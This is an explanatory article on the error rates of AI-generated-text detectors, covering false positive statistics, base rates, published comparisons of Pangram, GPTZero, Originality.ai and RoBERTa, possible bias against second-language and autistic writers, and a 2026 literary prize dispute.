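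Long documents need their own calibration. Pangram (2026) says version 3.1 of its detector splits a text into windows and labels each one. If one in 1,000 human-written windows is wrongly labelled as machine-generated, and a school acts on any flagged window, a human-written report with 20 windows has up to a 2% chance of leading to a false accusation.

### How many human texts a low rate requires

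A detector can produce no false positives in a test even if its true false positive rate is above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent texts is (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *r*, so seeing none in 300 texts is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. If there is one false positive, reaching the same conclusion takes about 4.7 ÷ *r* texts.

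| Rate to rule out | Texts needed with no false positives | Texts needed with one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| 0.0041% | 73,000 | 116,000 |

The last row is the rate that Pangram gives for its current detector.

These numbers hold only if the texts are independent. A person whose style resembles machine text will tend to trigger false positives repeatedly, so a builder learns less from 500 passages by 100 writers than from 500 passages by 500 writers. If each writer's passages were either all flagged or all cleared, only the number of writers would matter.

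### Why the share of machine texts matters

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts, has a false positive rate of 1%, and checks 1,000 texts.

| | 100 machine texts | 10 machine texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine texts flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Human texts flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9 of 99 (9%) | About 10 of 19 (52%) |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second, it has fewer machine texts to find and slightly more human texts to get wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of machine texts,

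share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − p) ÷ (FPR × (1 − p) + detection rate × p)

where FPR is the false positive rate. A stricter threshold helps most when machine texts are rare. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, the second column would have 8 correct flags and 1 wrong one.

The share of machine texts is usually unknown, but a builder who knows both error rates can estimate it from the share of texts flagged:

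p = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (detection rate − FPR)

In the second column the detector flags 1.89% of the texts, and (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) recovers the true 1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. It estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, ranging from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least. A flag is therefore more likely to be right on a page from the least-linked sites than on one from the most-linked, even if the detector's error rates are the same for both.

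The risk of a false accusation also grows with each essay a student submits. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false positives if their errors are unrelated. In the same study, the open Pangram model and Binoculars wrongly flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, or 0.3%. This is close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. However, requiring agreement also lets more machine text through.

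### Three commercial detectors on the same passages

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. For each of 1,992 human passages from before 2020, they had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a passage each, of similar length and on the same topic. Neither author reports a financial interest.

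The table gives the range of error rates over the two genres in each length group and, for missed texts, over the four generators.

| Passages | Error | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short: product and restaurant reviews | Human flagged | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% | 0.5–0.8% | 31–52% |
| | Machine missed | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.0% | 17–51% |
| Medium: blogs and news | Human flagged | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–0.1% | 65–78% |
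| | Machine missed | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% | 0–1.0% | 6–29% |
| Long: novels and résumés | Human flagged | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% | 0% | 53–69% |
| | Machine missed | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% | 0% | 1–22% |

All three commercial detectors did worse on short passages, which averaged about 80 to 130 words. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram missed up to 22% of machine texts and GPTZero up to 44%, but both figures seem to come from groups of only nine news passages. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages under 50 words as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test.

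The table overstates every detector's performance because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to maximise the gap between the true and false positive rates on the test passages themselves, separately for each genre. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. A user would need labelled texts in every genre to find such thresholds, and would have to know the genre of each new document.

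They also tried one threshold for everything and then capped the false positive rate. The next table gives the share of machine texts each detector missed, again as a range over the four generators.

| Threshold | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 for all texts | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Cap of 1% on false positives | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–14% | 0.05–0.3% | over 99% |
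| Cap of 0.5% on false positives | 100% | 0.8–23% | 0.1–0.4% | over 99% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates were 0.7% for GPTZero, 0.1% for Originality.ai, zero for Pangram and 95% for RoBERTa. Originality.ai ranked the passages well, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre and for every generator, but it missed many machine-generated texts because 0.5 was too high a threshold on its scale.

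Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets the 0.5% cap without losing much detection. GPTZero probably failed so badly at that cap because its scores were coarse. Its false positive rate was 0.71%, or 14 human passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have scored above 0.9. If they tied at the maximum score with most of the machine texts, no threshold could exclude any of them without also missing those machine texts.

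Jabarian and Imas used a GPTZero output field that averages the probabilities of a document's sentences. GPTZero objects that this was the wrong field, since it provides others for classifying whole documents. The company reran the test with its document labels and reports that it caught 99.3% of machine texts with one false positive, a rate of 0.05%. It reports that Pangram caught 98.9%, also with one false positive.

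The objection is sound, since an average over sentences isn't the probability that a model wrote the document. But the rerun also used a newer version of the detector, from December 2025, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the field. GPTZero did the rerun itself, on a benchmark that was already public.

The benchmark is too small to rank the best detectors at very low false accusation rates. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but one wrongly flagged passage in 1,992 is already 0.05%, five times the limit. Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa all had that 0.05% rate under this cap.

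### The maker's figures and later tests

Glickenhaus and colleagues at Pangram described Pangram 4 in a technical report in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), the detector had a detection rate of 99.66% and a false positive rate of 0.0041%, about one human document in 24,000, in the company's own benchmarks. The company reports 14 times fewer false positives than with the previous version.

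The false positive rate comes from a million samples of English web text, so it corresponds to 41 errors. eesel AI quotes a 95% interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%. The interval for 41 independent errors would normally be wider, roughly 0.0029% to 0.0056%, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

The kind of text matters much more. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, the company's description of the previous version, list separate rates:

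| Human texts | False positive rate | Number of texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Academic writing in English | 0.02% | 62,971 |
| Long creative writing in English | 0.01% | 10,495 |
| Poetry | 0.49% | 12,769 |
| Academic writing after Google Translate | 0.17% | 600 |
| Speeches | 0.00% | 1,058 |

Poems were falsely flagged about 50 times as often as long creative prose. The rate for translated writing is based on a single error. No speeches were falsely flagged, but that only rules out rates above about 0.3%. Masrour and colleagues also warn that lists, manuals, reference sections and templated writing are more prone to false positives.

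Independent results for Pangram 4 are consistent with the company's claim but cannot confirm it exactly. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, compared with about 0.8 expected at the company's rate. Two flags make a rate above 0.03% unlikely, but the true rate could still be several times the company's figure.

Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 and the June 2026 versions of its two main rivals on 495 passages by humans and 297 by AI models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages from short, ordinary prompts.

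| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 297 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 295 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 296 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were among the 165 fiction passages, a false positive rate of almost 10% in that genre. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which models imitated a particular author's style.

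The human passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If the passages are independent, finding no false positives rules out false positive rates above 0.6%. If the detector tends to get all of an author's passages right or all of them wrong, the same result rules out only rates above about 3%.

### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors treat groups of writers unequally is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the eighth-graders' essays. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) summarise the study in *Different Time, Different Language* before testing its claims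 in Czech.

All seven detectors flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have all flagged at most 3%. Seven flags on an essay were therefore much weaker evidence than they would have seemed to the student's teacher.

Liang and colleagues attributed the errors to the low perplexity of writing with a limited vocabulary, and the flagged essays did have low perplexities. But the two groups differed in age and in the test they were taking, as well as in first language.

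In *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared native and non-native speakers who had taken the same exam, the GRE. They built their own detectors from linguistic features and perplexity, and found almost perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. A detector can therefore use perplexity and still be fair, at least if it is trained on the kind of essay it will judge. The result does not show that general-purpose detectors are fair, since Jiang and colleagues did not set out to build one.

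Al Ali and colleagues used essays by learners of Czech and by native schoolchildren. They also made a smaller comparison of 29 advanced learners and 29 native speakers aged 16 to 18. They tested a simple classifier based on word counts, a neural detector built on the Czech model RobeCzech, and a commercial detector, Plagramme. The table gives false positive rates.

| Detector | Learners | Native children | Advanced learners | Native, 16–18 |
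|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word counts | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| RobeCzech | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 3.5% |

No detector consistently flagged the learners' essays falsely more often. However, Plagramme scored at most 100 essays per group, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

An earlier version of the RobeCzech detector did seem biased against learners, with false positive rates of 47.6% for learners and 28.4% for native children. Al Ali and colleagues traced the gap to non-breaking spaces, invisible formatting characters that appeared only in the native children's files. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for native children rose to 57.6%, higher than the learners' rate. The way essays are stored can thus create a difference in false positive rates between two groups of writers.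 The rates in the table come from a version they retrained with random characters and spaces added to the texts.

Perplexity does not explain the errors in Czech. The learners' essays had a higher average surprisal than the native children's, 3.48 against 3.19. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that grammatical mistakes make words harder to predict, and that in Czech, with its many word endings, this outweighs the effect of a small vocabulary. Within the human texts and within the machine texts, surprisal correlated only weakly with the detectors' scores.

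They also ran Plagramme on Liang and colleagues' English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is far below the 2023 average, but a school could hardly accept it. The TOEFL essays had lower surprisal (2.50 against 2.99), but surprisal barely correlated with Plagramme's scores, so something else must account for most of the gap.

Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, according to Masrour and colleagues. With so few essays, this result only rules out a false positive rate above about 3%. The essays have also been public since 2023, and Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train on public benchmarks.

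### Autistic writers

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tests whether detectors flag autistic people's writing more often, a common complaint. It compares about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. It uses only one detector, OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa model, which was designed to recognise GPT-2 text.

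The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged and were more common in the autism forums, so the study repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per 1,000 posts.

Perplexity and variation in sentence length do not explain this gap. Both were about equal in the two groups, or slightly higher in the autism forums, where the popular account would predict lower values. The gap also remained after controlling for both.

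The comparison is rough. It uses forum membership as a proxy for autism, and some people in each group belong in the other, which would tend to hide a real difference. The forums also discuss different subjects, which could create a difference unrelated to how autistic people write. The result is a reason to test current detectors on essays by writers whose diagnosis is known, but it does not give an error rate for any detector.

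Jabarian and Imas tested what appears to be the same detector or a close relative, and it flagged 95% of their human passages at a threshold of 0.5. The texts differed, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 95%. One of the two studies may have the labels reversed. If theirs does, the old detector's real fault on their data was that it missed almost all modern machine text.

### The Caine Prize story and what an error rate says about it

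In October 2026, a dispute over a short story drew public attention to these questions. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", and Vauhini Vara then reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story as AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work.

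In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that people who call Pangram "accurate" misunderstand what accuracy measures. It combines false accusations with missed machine text, and readers need both rates, since a program that always answers "human" makes no false accusations but also detects nothing. She criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that give only one rate, such as detecting 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, or producing no false positives on 25,996 student essays. She sees the larger story as one about racism and the proof of authorship that people demand of Black writers.

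Bender is right that neither figure is enough alone, although Pangram's technical report gives both rates. She also finds the zero suspicious, because perfect results often point to a faulty test, such as one whose texts were in the training data. The zero is weak evidence of a fault. At a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a test of 25,996 essays would produce about one false positive on average, and about a third of such tests would produce none. Training on the test texts is a more serious concern, because the essays come from a public collection and Pangram's retraining loop searches large archives for human texts that its detector gets wrong.

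Two replies to the critics addressed that concern. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Whitcomb (2026) ran Pangram on two unpublished novels he wrote years before ChatGPT and on some of his recent unpublished blog posts. It flagged none of the 80,000 words. Pangram cannot have trained on unpublished novels, so this test avoids the problem, but it covers only one writer.

Whitcomb also reports a test by the blogger Cremieux, who ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine. If so, this is good evidence against a very high false positive rate on the magazine's articles, but 150 articles are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. The older passages in Epoch AI's test and the web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated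 web content* had been public for years, so some could have been in Pangram's training data.

None of these tests measured the false positive rate on literary short stories by African writers. That rate would matter most here, and it could be higher or lower than the average for web text. The next table assumes a detection rate of 99.66% and shows how the false positive rate affects the share of flagged stories that a person wrote without a model.

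| False positive rate | 1% of stories are machine text | 20% are machine text |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0041% (Pangram 4, web text) | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.49% (Pangram 3.3, poetry) | 33% | 1.9% |

The poetry rate comes from an older version and a different kind of writing, so it only illustrates how far a genre can depart from the average. The "one in 24,000" in the first row is the share of human texts that the detector flags, not the chance that a flagged author wrote the story. Calculating that chance also requires the share of machine texts among the entries.

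If the false positive rate for such stories is near the low published average, most flagged stories are machine text, and an editor has good reason to ask questions. But that average describes a large group of documents, and any false positives may be concentrated among writers with a particular style or background. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes the related point that one can accept a detector's high measured accuracy and still doubt whether its output reveals a text's origin regardless of context. Dated drafts, a document's edit history or the writer's earlier work can provide evidence about a particular story that an average error rate does not include.
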